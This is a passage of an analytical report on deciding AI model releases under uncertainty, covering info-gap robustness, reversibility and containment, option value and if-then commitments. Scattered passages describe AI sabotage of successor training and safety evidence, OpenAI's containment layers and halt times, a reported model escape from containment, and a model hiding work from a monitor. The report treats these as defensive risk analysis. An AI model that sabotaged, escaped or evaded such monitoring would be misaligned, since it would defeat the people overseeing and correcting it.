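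Engineers use both measures outside safety work. *Application of information gap decision theory in practical energy problems* (2019) describes an energy operator who sets a limit on total cost, then looks for the greatest uncertainty at which the cost is sure to stay below that limit. An operator might reasonably give up some robustness for a chance of cheaper power. A company deciding about a pathogen hazard has much less reason to do so, because any windfall would go mainly to the company and its customers, while the loss could fall on anyone.

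### Is a robustness of 7 enough?

The calculation doesn't determine how much robustness an option needs. A score of 7 would be generous for the load on a bracket, but errors that large may be ordinary in estimates of AI misuse. In the computer-crime study by Murray and colleagues, human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold over the increase in total risk. If the specialists' figure of 50 were too low by a factor of ten, *u* would be 500, and A, B and C would all miss the requirement.

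The company should therefore compare the robustness with the errors people have made in similar estimates. For instance, it could ask its specialists to forecast the results of laboratory trials and then measure their errors. This evidence would be imperfect, because forecasting a trial is easier than forecasting how many people will attempt an attack, but it would show whether the specialists tend to miss by 20% or by a factor of five.

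The robustness score can also be turned into a claim that someone has to defend. Choosing C for its robustness makes sense only if the company is prepared to act as though *u* will not exceed 400.

### Searching outward from a poor estimate

The most persistent critic of info-gap theory is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who has argued against it since 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". Ben-Haim offers the method for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess and nobody has grounds for saying how likely any value is. Sniedovich's main complaint is that under those conditions there is no reason to expect the truth to lie near the estimate (*Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich 2022). An analyst who searches outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure may never examine most of the possible values.

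Sniedovich says that Ben-Haim has reinvented the "radius of stability", a measure that engineers have used since the 1960s. For an electricity grid, it might be the amount by which demand can rise before the voltage collapses. The radius is useful there because operators can measure present demand and want to know about modest departures from it, but nobody can measure *u* that way.

This kind of search can reject a good option. A fifth option might have monitoring that tightens automatically once misuse reaches 70, so it would meet the requirement at every value of *u* except those between 60 and 70. Its robustness from an estimate of 50 would be only 0.2, while A's is 0.6, even though A fails at every value above 80.

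The company's four options don't have this problem as long as *u* is the only uncertain factor. Greater misuse never helps any of them, so an option that fails at one value of *u* fails at every higher value. At a requirement of 20, A breaks even at 80, B at 300 and C at 400, the same limits as in scenario discovery when the safeguards work as planned. The robustness score is the break-even value divided by the estimate, minus 1. Changing the estimate from 50 to 10 raises all three scores but leaves C first, B second and A last. The ranking follows the break-even values, so Sniedovich's objection doesn't affect it in this simple case, but info-gap analysis also adds little to a list of those values.

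The objection matters more when the safeguards may also fall short. Suppose *k* can exceed its planned value of 1 by the same fraction *h*. At *h* = 1, misuse could be twice the estimate and the safeguards could let through twice as much as planned, so the harm that gets through B or C could be four times what the company expected. Now suppose a rival team of specialists, unconvinced by the evidence against low values, estimates *u* at 10.

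| Option | Robustness at 20 if *u* is estimated at 50 | Robustness at 20 if *u* is estimated at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: publish the weights | 0.6 | 7 |
| B: monitored interface | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| C: vetted users only | 1.8 | 5.3 |

The company should choose C under the first estimate and publish the weights under the second. The better choice changes at an estimate of 16.

A gains from a low estimate of *u* because it has no safeguards that could fail, so only an error in *u* affects it. Even a large percentage error in a low *u* adds little misuse, but the same percentage error in *k* does as much damage as before. C can score 5.3 only if it withstands misuse of 63 with safeguards that leak more than six times as much as planned.

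That is worse than anything in the company's 25 futures, which stopped at *k* = 5. If *k* can't exceed 5, C meets the requirement wherever A does, because A needs *u* to be at most 80, and 5 × 80 is 400, C's limit. C also meets it in many futures where A fails. So A can't be more likely to succeed than C, whatever the probabilities, yet the info-gap ranking puts A first. Capping *k* at 5 in the error model raises C only to 7, level with A, because the ranking depends only on how each option does in the worst combination in each set.

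Some users of the method have tried to justify starting from the estimate. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey on flood risk, which assumes that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Sniedovich replies that Ben-Haim's books contain no such assumption and that it conflicts with the method's claim to work without likelihoods. He seems right about the conflict. The assumption may be sensible for flood levels, but the biology company would need evidence for it, and its specialists have already said they could be badly wrong.

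Sniedovich's remedy is to examine the whole range of possible values, or a large enough sample of it, which brings the company back to something like robust decision-making. A quicker check is to repeat the info-gap analysis from every estimate that an informed person will defend. Here C ranks first for any estimate from just above 16 up to C's limit of 400, so two specialists who estimate 50 and 200 can disagree without affecting the decision.

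### Is it only maximin?

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is a form of maximin. His proof treats the decision as a game in which the company picks an option and a horizon *h*, then an opponent picks the most damaging value within that horizon. If the option still meets the requirement, the company scores *h*. Choosing the most robust option is the same as maximising that score against the opponent.

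*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) compares three ways of making decisions under severe uncertainty and supports much of this. It shows that, under fairly mild conditions, info-gap analysis gives the same solution as a worst-case rule applied at a particular horizon of uncertainty.

But the company would choose D under maximin and B or C under info-gap analysis. The difference comes from how extreme a worst case each method uses. The company applied maximin to values of *u* up to 1,000. If it had stopped at 400, it would have chosen C, with a worst result of 20. If it had stopped at 250, it would have chosen B, with a worst result of 30. Info-gap analysis leads to the same choices at requirements of 20 and 30 when only *u* is uncertain.

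In response to the comparison, Ben-Haim argues that his method doesn't presume anyone knows the worst case. This difference matters in practice, even if Sniedovich's mathematics is correct. The board still has to judge how much it needs, but it may well be able to say "we need at least 20 a year from this release" when nobody can say how bad misuse could get.

### Ben-Haim's defence

A reader of *Managing innovation dilemmas* asked why anyone should leave out probabilities when experts can usually supply some. Ben-Haim agreed that people should use probabilities they know, but said they don't know them in some important situations, such as those involving future inventions or an adversary's intentions. The pathogen hazard involves both, since its likelihood depends on what later models can do and on how many people want to start an epidemic.

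The same reader thought the method too cautious because it seemed to rule out any plan that might lose more than a fixed amount. Ben-Haim replied that decision-makers control how cautious it is by choosing what result to require, since a more modest requirement gives more robustness. This answers the objection for a company that is free to choose its requirement. But if the requirement comes from outside, such as staying solvent, the company can't relax it, and the method will be as cautious as the reader feared.

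In a 2012 article listed in Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, Ben-Haim says that robust decisions made without probabilities are sometimes good probabilistic bets. The company's case is an example when only *u* is uncertain. C meets the requirement at every value of *u* up to 400 and B only up to 300, so C is at least as likely to succeed as B whatever the probabilities are. If *k* is uncertain as well, this guarantee can fail, because the method could rank A above an option that is at least as likely to succeed.

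The defence is therefore strongest for a decision with one uncertain quantity whose growth can only make the outcome worse. With two or more, the result may depend on how the analyst weighs an error in one against an error in another, and assuming the same fractional error in each is only a convention. If the company has tested its safeguards thoroughly but knows almost nothing about the people who might misuse the model, it should allow for a much larger error in *u* than in *k*.

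### A comparison on climate policy

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap analysis and robust decision-making to the same choice between paths for greenhouse gas emissions, in a world where the climate might change suddenly once it passed an unknown threshold. Hall had written about info-gap analysis with Ben-Haim, and Lempert helped to develop robust decision-making.

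Sniedovich's 2011 review describes an earlier draft, which tested four strategies against 2,662 futures using DICE, an economic model of climate change. The modellers had added a possible collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, if carbon dioxide rose above an uncertain level.

Hall and colleagues reached similar but not identical recommendations with the two methods. They also found that the methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

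The two methods can give similar results, as they do with the company's figures. At a requirement of 20, both rank C first, B second and A third. At a requirement of 30, both rank B first, and it passes in 8 of the 25 futures, compared with 7 for C and 5 for A. The methods' rankings differ if the estimate of *u* is 10 and *k* may also be wrong, because only the robustness score depends on an estimate.

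Sniedovich criticised the draft for running a local search when it would have been easy to check all four strategies in all 2,662 futures. His criticism is fair for small problems, and the biology company, with four options and 25 futures, should check every option in every future. He also objected to the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options, because Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust one. Both descriptions are partly right, because info-gap analysis gives the company a ranking for each requirement but no ranking of B and C that holds for all of them.

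### Applications to AI

Researchers have explored info-gap theory in fields including engineering safety, conservation, medicine and finance, but nobody seems to have published an info-gap analysis of a decision to release an AI model. The analysis takes less arithmetic than robust decision-making, but it needs an estimate and a requirement. The obstacle is that most developers have published neither for their most serious hazards.

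Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism, which put the damage at about $100 billion a year, can serve as a simple example. If a company required the damage to stay below exactly that figure, the robustness would be roughly zero, because any underestimate of the deaths would break the requirement. If the company priced each death at a quarter of Righetti's figure, the deaths could be four times the estimate before the damage reached the limit, a robustness of 3. Cutting the price of a death to a quarter therefore offsets a fourfold underestimate of the deaths, and a company could raise the robustness this way without changing the forecast.

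### Recording the analysis

A robustness score means very little without the estimate and the error model used to calculate it. The biology company's register entry could look like this.

| What to record | The biology company's entry |
|---|---|
| The estimate and its source | *u* = 50, from outside specialists who say it could be badly wrong; *k* = 1, from the design of the safeguards |
| The error model | *u* and *k* may each exceed the estimate by the same fraction, with no upper limit; a second version lets only *u* vary |
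| The requirement, and who set it | A net result of at least 20 a year, which the board fixed before the analysis |
| The robustness of each option | A 0.6, B 1.4 and C 1.8; with only *u* varying, A 0.6, B 5 and C 7; D fails |
| What would change the ranking | An estimate of *u* below 16, which puts A ahead of C if *k* may also vary, or a requirement above about 26.7, which puts B ahead of C |

Whoever reviews the entry can use the last row to see when to reopen it. If new evidence lowers the estimate of *u* from 50 to 30, the scores change but the company can keep its decision. A board that raises its requirement to 30 has to choose again.

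## Reversibility and containment: whether a mistake can be undone or kept small

The staged release did well across many possible futures because the company could withdraw the model if misuse turned out to be severe. A company that can easily correct a mistake doesn't need to know much about how likely the mistake is. So the company can also judge a release by what it could do if the release turned out to be a mistake.

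People often treat three questions as one: whether a company can withdraw its decision, whether anyone can undo the effects, and whether the harm will stay small in the meantime. The answers can differ, as they did for chlorofluorocarbons. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out these refrigerants, and manufacturers have almost entirely stopped making them, but scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state until about 2066.

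### Withdrawal, recovery and containment

A company tests whether it can withdraw a decision by identifying the action that would reverse it, who can take that action, and the last moment at which it would work, called the last point of recall. This point comes just before the upload if the company publishes the model's weights, but may never arrive if the model runs only on the company's own servers.

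The test for recovery is how closely the best possible repair would return the world to its state before the decision, how long it would take and what it would cost. RPC counts a harm as irreversible if reversing it would be impossible or very expensive, or if later interventions would be much less effective. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a forest regrown on farmland may look just like the one that farmers cleared, although its ecology differs. A useful assessment therefore describes what would still be missing after the repair.

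Containment depends on a race between the response and the harm. The company first states the most harm it could accept, then checks whether

*time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time for the harm to reach that bound*

Suppose a faulty AI agent is corrupting a network of linked databases, and each one it corrupts gives it access to more. It starts with 10, the number doubles every two hours, and the company can repair up to 1,000. The agent reaches that limit after a little over 13 hours. If the company takes six hours to detect the problem, two to decide what to do and one to halt the agent, the agent corrupts about 230 databases, which the company can repair. If detection takes twelve hours, the agent corrupts about 1,800. Even an instant halt would then leave 1,280 corrupted, so the company should work on detection first.

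This calculation doesn't use the probability that the agent goes wrong. It does use a rate of spread, which could be wrong, but the company can work out how large an error it could tolerate. If the company takes nine hours to respond, it passes as long as the number of corrupted databases takes more than about 80 minutes to double.

Shutting off the source of a harm works as containment only if the harm then stops. Switching off a model would not stop an epidemic that someone had started with its help. For the pathogen hazard, the time available to intervene runs from a user's first suspicious request until that user knows enough to continue without the model.

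### Why an open option is worth something

Two papers explain why a decision-maker might accept a loss to avoid an irreversible choice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of natural land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners can postpone the road and still build it later, but they can't bring back the old forests once they are destroyed.

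Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with two periods. If the planners build now, they have the road in both periods, whatever they learn about the forest. If they wait, they can choose the better course once they know more. The value of keeping that choice is

*option value = average of the best result in each case − best average result from one fixed choice*

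It can't be negative, because planners who know the facts can always do what they would have done without them.

In the OECD's example, waiting and then preserving a forest yields 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then developing the land yields 140 in either case. Planners who wait can choose once they know the forest's value, so they can get 320 or 140, while planners who commit to preserving it forever get 320 or 60. The argument counts against permanent refusals as well as hasty approvals, so a company that withholds a model should usually set a date for reconsidering.

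Fisher stresses that waiting has value only if the planners learn something and are still free to act on it. The OECD adds that delay is useless if nothing can resolve the ignorance. A company that postpones a release "until we know more" should be able to say what it expects to learn and when.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Option value is also not always large. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

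### The biology model over two years

Suppose the biology company's safeguards work as planned, and it will learn the yearly misuse harm, *u*, at the end of the first year. The value of *u* is either 10 or 1,000. If the company publishes the weights at once, it is committed for both years. If it waits, it can publish them in the second year if *u* is 10 or withdraw the model if *u* is 1,000.

| First-year choice | Second-year choice | Two-year total if *u* = 10 | Two-year total if *u* = 1,000 |
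|---|---|---|---|
| A: publish the weights | None: nobody can recall them | 180 | −1,800 |
| B: monitored interface | A or D, depending on *u* | 168 | −120 |
| C: vetted users only | A or D, depending on *u* | 129.5 | −10 |
| D: no release | A or D, if the company can still learn *u* | 90 | 0 |

Starting with B instead of A is 12 units worse if misuse is mild and 1,680 units better if it is severe. If *p* is the chance of severe misuse, the two choices are equally good when 12 × (1 − *p*) = 1,680 × *p*, which makes *p* about 0.7%, or 1 in 140. The company can therefore choose without estimating *p*, as long as it can judge whether *p* is above or below that. Anyone who wants to publish now has to argue that it is below.

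That figure is low largely because the company has a chance to learn. If it had to keep its first choice for both years, A would beat B whenever *p* was below 1.5%. If *p* is 1%, for example, A averages 80.1 a year and B 76, so a company that looked only at averages would publish. But B averages only about 4 units less than A in the first year, and knowing *u* before the second year is worth 9 by the formula for option value. Henry showed more generally that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

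The two assessors earlier chose differently between A and B because the first gave *u* = 1,000 a 0.1% chance and the second gave it 1%. When learning is taken into account, both should start with B. Over two years, starting with B averages 163.4 on the first assessor's figures, against 161.8 for publishing at once. On the second assessor's figures, it averages 160.8, against 144.

A longer period strengthens the case for waiting, because the loss from waiting the first year stays the same while the harm from published weights continues. Over ten years, the break-even chance falls to about 0.13%. Imperfect learning weakens the case only slightly on these figures. If the company missed severe misuse half the time and then published, the break-even chance over two years would still be just under 1%.

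The row for option D depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive over time whether or not the development went ahead. A company that withholds its model might learn about misuse from laboratory trials or from other companies' models. But if it can learn *u* only by watching its own users, it won't learn it by waiting a year, and a small, reversible release may be the better way to find out.

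### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet see why they should. By the time use has revealed its harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and car engines and refineries came to depend on it. Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, did so in 2021.

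Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct quickly and cheaply, and then to look for errors. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is particularly useful when people don't know what harms are possible, because a company can make its product easy to withdraw without first listing them all. But the company still has to notice a harm when it occurs, and monitoring tends to detect the kinds of harm its designers expected.

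For the biology company, the danger is that hospitals and laboratories will come to depend on option B so heavily during the first year that the company can't withdraw it. If this happens and *u* is 1,000, B loses 120 in each of the two years, or 240 in total, and the break-even chance rises only from 0.71% to 0.76%. B still has a large advantage over A, but the company goes on losing 120 every year after that. It could reduce this danger by offering contracts that expire and asking hospitals to keep an alternative working.

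### Containment rules in biology and space

Biologists have used containment to decide which experiments to allow when nobody could estimate the risk. In 1974 several leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how likely an altered bacterium was to escape and cause disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could resume.

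The scientists agreed to match the containment to a rough judgement of the hazard, which they admitted would be partly intuitive at first. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available, so they agreed not to do them. The US government issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated and the feared harms did not appear.

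Laboratories now use four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 covers the most dangerous ones, such as those that cause often-fatal disease, can spread through the air in a laboratory and have no vaccine or treatment. Under American guidance, if a new microbe is closely related to one at level 4, laboratories must keep it at level 4 until they have enough data to justify a lower level.

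The rules for bringing samples back from Mars go further, because nobody knows whether Mars has any life. International guidelines treat the samples as hazardous until scientists have sterilised them or shown them to be safe. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or more below one in a million. This limit applies to the probability that a container leaks, which engineers can estimate far better than how dangerous Martian life might be, because they can build the container and test it by dropping and heating it.

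When containment fails, the speed of the response matters. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, in England, probably through leaking drains. Officials banned the movement of livestock on the day they confirmed the first case, and the disease reached eight farms. In the 2001 epidemic, which did not come from a laboratory, the virus had reached at least 57 farms before anyone confirmed a case, and it eventually infected more than 2,000. The 2001 epidemic was larger partly because infected sheep had passed through busy markets, but those sales did so much damage because nobody yet knew about the disease.

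AI developers can adopt similar rules, but with less confidence that they will work. A capable model can search its containment for weak points, as can people who want to misuse it, whereas a virus does not. Containment that held one model also may not hold its successor, while a physical container that passes its tests this year will probably pass them next year.

### Published weights, hosted models, internal use and slow dependence

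The three tests give very different results for different ways of using AI.

| Use of AI | Can the company withdraw it? | Can anyone undo the effects? | What limits the harm meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No, once other people have copies | Rarely | Only defences outside the company |
| Hosted model | Yes, often within minutes | Not the answers it has already given | Monitoring, filters and blocked accounts |
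| Internal use | Yes | Often, if somebody notices in time | Restricted access and monitoring |
| Growing social dependence | Yes, but withdrawal may hurt users | Partly, over years | Very little |

A company that publishes a model's weights can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. It usually can't see how those people use the model either, so it loses the ability to detect a problem as well as the ability to stop it. The danger may fade as defences improve, so reversibility is a matter of degree here too, but the company doesn't control how soon that happens. Theft has much the same result, so Option B is reversible only while the company can protect the weights.

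A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it later, but can't take back the answers it has already given. If the biology model explains a dangerous technique to someone, closing that person's account doesn't remove the explanation from their notes. For this hazard, filters that block the answer beforehand therefore matter more than the ability to switch the model off. Switching it off would help much more against fraud, which needs a steady supply of new messages.

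The few people who use a model internally often give it more freedom than customers would, so internal use may be less safe than their small number suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers AI systems that might sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence that a company uses to judge their safety. It says that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Staff who find altered code can usually restore an earlier version, but if they miss it, they may use the altered system to build and test the next one.

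Social dependence on an AI system may develop without any single event to detect. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users complained, including some who had grown attached to it. Although the company was technically able to withdraw the model, users' attachment made doing so difficult. Dependence of this kind spreads over years, but if researchers need even longer to agree that it is harmful, it fails the containment test just as a fast computer virus does. A company could measure reliance from the first month and decide in advance how it would wean users off the product.

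### OpenAI's containment and halt times

OpenAI has published more of the relevant figures than are usually available for these tests. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers a model's progress from research to internal use to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

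During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported this change in October. Three layers separate a model from the internet: limits on what each job may do, virtual machines, and a barrier around the whole computing cluster. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through them.

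The model loses much of this containment when staff start using it, because it can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more heavily on alignment tests and monitoring at this stage. After release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users across several accounts and offers some of its models' strongest abilities in biology and cyber defence only to vetted users, much like option C.

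OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for research jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down. This is a sound design, since a failure causes a needless interruption instead of leaving the model uncontrolled. But the 35 seconds do not include the time before a person or system decides to intervene.

The other times are much longer. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, the company expected them to pause the activity. A response could therefore take an hour, and the 35-second halt would be about 1% of that. The monitoring also adds roughly 20%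 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

An incident in September shows why a company should measure every part of its response. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An assessor who counted only the detection time would have underestimated the total response time by a factor of about 11.

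OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models have moved beyond their intended boundaries despite existing controls, so an assessor should not assume that containment will hold just because its designers expect it to. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That would require a review while stopping is still fairly easy.

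### When delay cannot be undone

Critics of waiting reply that the harm from delay can be irreversible too. Approving a drug later doesn't help a patient who has already died. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where waiting avoids spending money that can't be recovered but allows further warming, which is also hard to reverse.

OpenAI describes a "defender's window" in computer security, a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage over attackers. Defenders may lose that advantage if they wait too long for the tools. Anthropic worries that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research.

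The company can include such losses in its two-year table. Suppose a year without open weights would mean permanently losing another 100 units of benefit if misuse is mild, perhaps because laboratories in poorer countries would miss the chance to stop a disease from becoming established. Starting with B would then lose 112 units of benefit in the mild case, and the break-even chance would rise from 0.7% to about 6%. Because this change is large, anyone who relies on the objection should name the lost benefit and explain why B couldn't deliver it and why nobody could make up for it later.

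Competition has less effect in this example. If a rival were certain to publish an equally capable model after one year, starting with B would still prevent most of the first year's harm, and the break-even chance would be about 1.5%. That chance would be much higher if the rival were going to publish next week, but then the company should have evidence of the rival's plans.

The objection is strongest against withholding a model completely, and weaker against a release that the company can take back. OpenAI's argument about defenders supports giving them early access, which a company can do without publishing the weights. But even if the company can revoke access, one dangerous answer may be enough to cause irreversible harm. For the pathogen hazard, the company should compare the benefits lost through delay with the harm that could occur before its filters or reviewers stopped a user.

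### Facts for the register

An entry that simply calls a release "reversible" gives a reviewer nothing to check. For option B, the biology company could record the following.

| What to record | The biology company's entry |
|---|---|
| Last point of recall | None while the weights stay private; the moment of theft or publication ends the company's control |
| Detection and halt times | Six hours to flag a suspicious pattern of requests, two for a reviewer to decide, five minutes to cut off access |
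| Spread during that time | Up to 40 answers to one user, who could pass them on to any number of people |
| Tested recovery | In the last drill, staff shut down all access in five minutes, but one hospital had no working alternative |
| What nobody can restore | Secrecy of the answers already given; lives lost in an outbreak |

The times should come from unannounced drills on the live system, including some at night and some in which the automatic halt doesn't work. The company should repeat the drills whenever it gives the model new tools or wider access, since either could let harm spread faster.

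## If-then commitments: acting on observable triggers

Drills can show how quickly the company could withdraw its biology model, but someone still has to decide when to withdraw it. If the company waits until trouble appears to decide, it will have customers to lose and rivals to worry about. With an if-then commitment, it promises in advance to take a stated action if it makes a stated observation.

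Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. In the basic form, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the release, or even further development, until they are.

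### The parts of a commitment

The primer's main example concerns advice on making weapons. It involves a hypothetical malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | How the harm could come about | A model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons |
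| Trigger | The observation that sets off the commitment | With the model's advice, such a person would have a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10% |
| Test | How anyone would find out | Novices use the model to attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Response | What the developer must do | Release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and protect the weights from terrorists |
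| Deadline | When the response must be ready | Before the developer releases or even stores such a model |
| Someone answerable | Who makes sure it happens | The board and outside auditors, and eventually a regulator |

Karnofsky calls the trigger a "tripwire". Without a test, nobody would know when to act, and without a deadline, a company could admit that its model had reached the trigger and then do nothing for a year.

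### From likelihood to observation

At the ammonia site, the engineers had to ask how likely a gas release was. Under an if-then commitment, the company instead asks whether its model has a particular capability yet, and it can test for that. People who disagree about the likelihood of harm may still agree on the commitment, because those who expect the capability next year will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests.

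Choosing the trigger still requires a judgement about likelihood. Suppose the company adopts the 10% figure. If five people a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, a model at the trigger would lead to a successful attack about every two years. If one person would try every 20 years, it would lead to one about every 200 years. A 10% trigger looks reckless in the first case and may be acceptable in the second, but nobody can measure how many people would try.

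In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He says the safeguards should also, in principle, prevent more expected damage than they cost. Both criteria require at least a rough idea of probability, and he accepts that judgements about likelihood and risk tolerance will always play a large part.

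He also reserves triggers for safeguards that are expensive or slow to build. A developer can adopt a cheap safeguard as soon as a threat seems plausible, so the biology company can make its model refuse to help with mirror bacteria without waiting for a trigger.

As with a tolerability limit, the company still gains something by judging the likelihood before any particular release depends on it.

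### What can serve as a trigger

A company can watch for more than dangerous capabilities.

| Kind of trigger | Example for the biology model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in for making a virus | Doesn't show whether anyone would misuse the model |
| Model behaviour | The model conceals part of its work from a monitor | The model may behave differently outside the test |
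| Incident | Police find the model's answers in a suspect's notes | May come too late |
| Usage | Twice as many accounts ask long series of questions about one virus | Most of these users may be doing legitimate research |
| Failed safeguard | Outside testers get past the filters within a day | Testers find only the weaknesses they look for |

AI companies mostly use capability triggers. Ziosi and colleagues object that these mainly show that harm is possible and often leave out circumstances that affect the risk, such as who might want to attack. They also find that companies pay less attention in their frameworks to how people can access a model and what tools it has.

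The company might combine several kinds of trigger because the harm in its formula depends on more than the model's capability. A more capable model can raise *u*, the yearly misuse harm with open weights, but *u* also depends on how many people want to misuse the model. Usage and incidents provide some evidence about those people. Failed safeguards provide evidence about *k*, which measures how far the safeguards leak beyond the plan. Suppose testers find that the monitored interface, option B, leaks twice as much as planned. Option B then meets the company's requirement of 20 a year only if *u* is at most 150, rather than the original 300. The company could commit to restricting the model to vetted users if testers find such a leak, and it wouldn't need a new estimate of *u* to act.

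Incident triggers work best for harms that start small. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where the first cases might lead banks to improve fraud detection before the losses become very large. They work less well for a hazard such as an epidemic, because the first incident could be catastrophic.

### Early-warning tests and limit tests

The ideal test of the weapons trigger would be to give determined novices the model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so the Carnegie Endowment primer describes several substitutes.

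The test closest to the real hazard uses a harmless microbe that presents similar difficulties to a dangerous one, much as Active Site's trial with novices did. This takes months and costs a lot. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and answer novices' questions by text message. The researchers can then see which steps the novices most need help with and turn those exchanges into quick tests, such as asking a model to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. The cheapest tests ask the model questions about biology or chemistry.

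These cheaper early-warning tests use tasks that are easier than the one the company is worried about. A model that fails such a test is probably far from the trigger, but if it passes, the company learns only that it needs a harder test.

Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", which are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. A model might pass a limit eval and still be unable to cause harm in the real world. But no practical test could then show that it was safe, so he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

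This leads to the more general rule of treating a trigger as met unless the tests rule it out. The biology company would start with the cheapest test and move to a harder one each time the model passed. If the model passed the limit test, or if the results were unclear, the company would begin its response. As in the stronger precautionary rules, the burden of proof is on the developer.

The company must also decide what counts as ruling something out. Suppose it wants to rule out a 10% success rate, and 20 novices try the limit test with the model's help and all fail. If the true rate were 10%, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time. With 29 novices, that chance falls below 5%, a common scientific standard. A company that has chosen this standard but tested only 20 novices has not ruled out the 10% rate and should treat the trigger as met.

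A test can understate what later users will get a model to do, and it can overstate the model's ability if it has memorised similar questions. The primer accepts that developers will probably never be able to rule out a capability completely, so people who think the danger is very large and close may find even this rule too permissive.

### How early the trigger must come

If the company waited for a model to reach a dangerous level, it would have no time to respond. It therefore needs a safety margin between the trigger and that level.

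Suppose the company tests its models' laboratory skill every two months, and its specialists think the present safeguards will stop being adequate at a score of 100. Scores double every four months as the company trains new versions, and stronger safeguards would take six months to build.

In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger just after a test. The company finds out two months later and needs another six months to build the safeguards. Scores double twice in those eight months, so the trigger must be at a quarter of the dangerous level, or 25.

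The tests may also understate what the model can do. If they may show only half of its true ability, a model whose true score is 25 might score only 12.5, so the trigger must be at 12.5. The general formula is

*trigger = dangerous level × share of ability shown ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

where the delay is the time between tests plus the time needed to build the safeguards. The table shows what happens if the tests do reveal only half of the model's ability.

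| Month | True ability | Test score | With a trigger of 12.5 | With a trigger of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 12.5 | Model reaches the trigger just after a test | |
| 2 | 35 | 18 | Company starts building safeguards | |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | | Model reaches the trigger just after a test |
| 6 | 71 | 35 | | Company starts building safeguards |
| 8 | 100 | 50 | Safeguards ready as danger begins | Danger begins |
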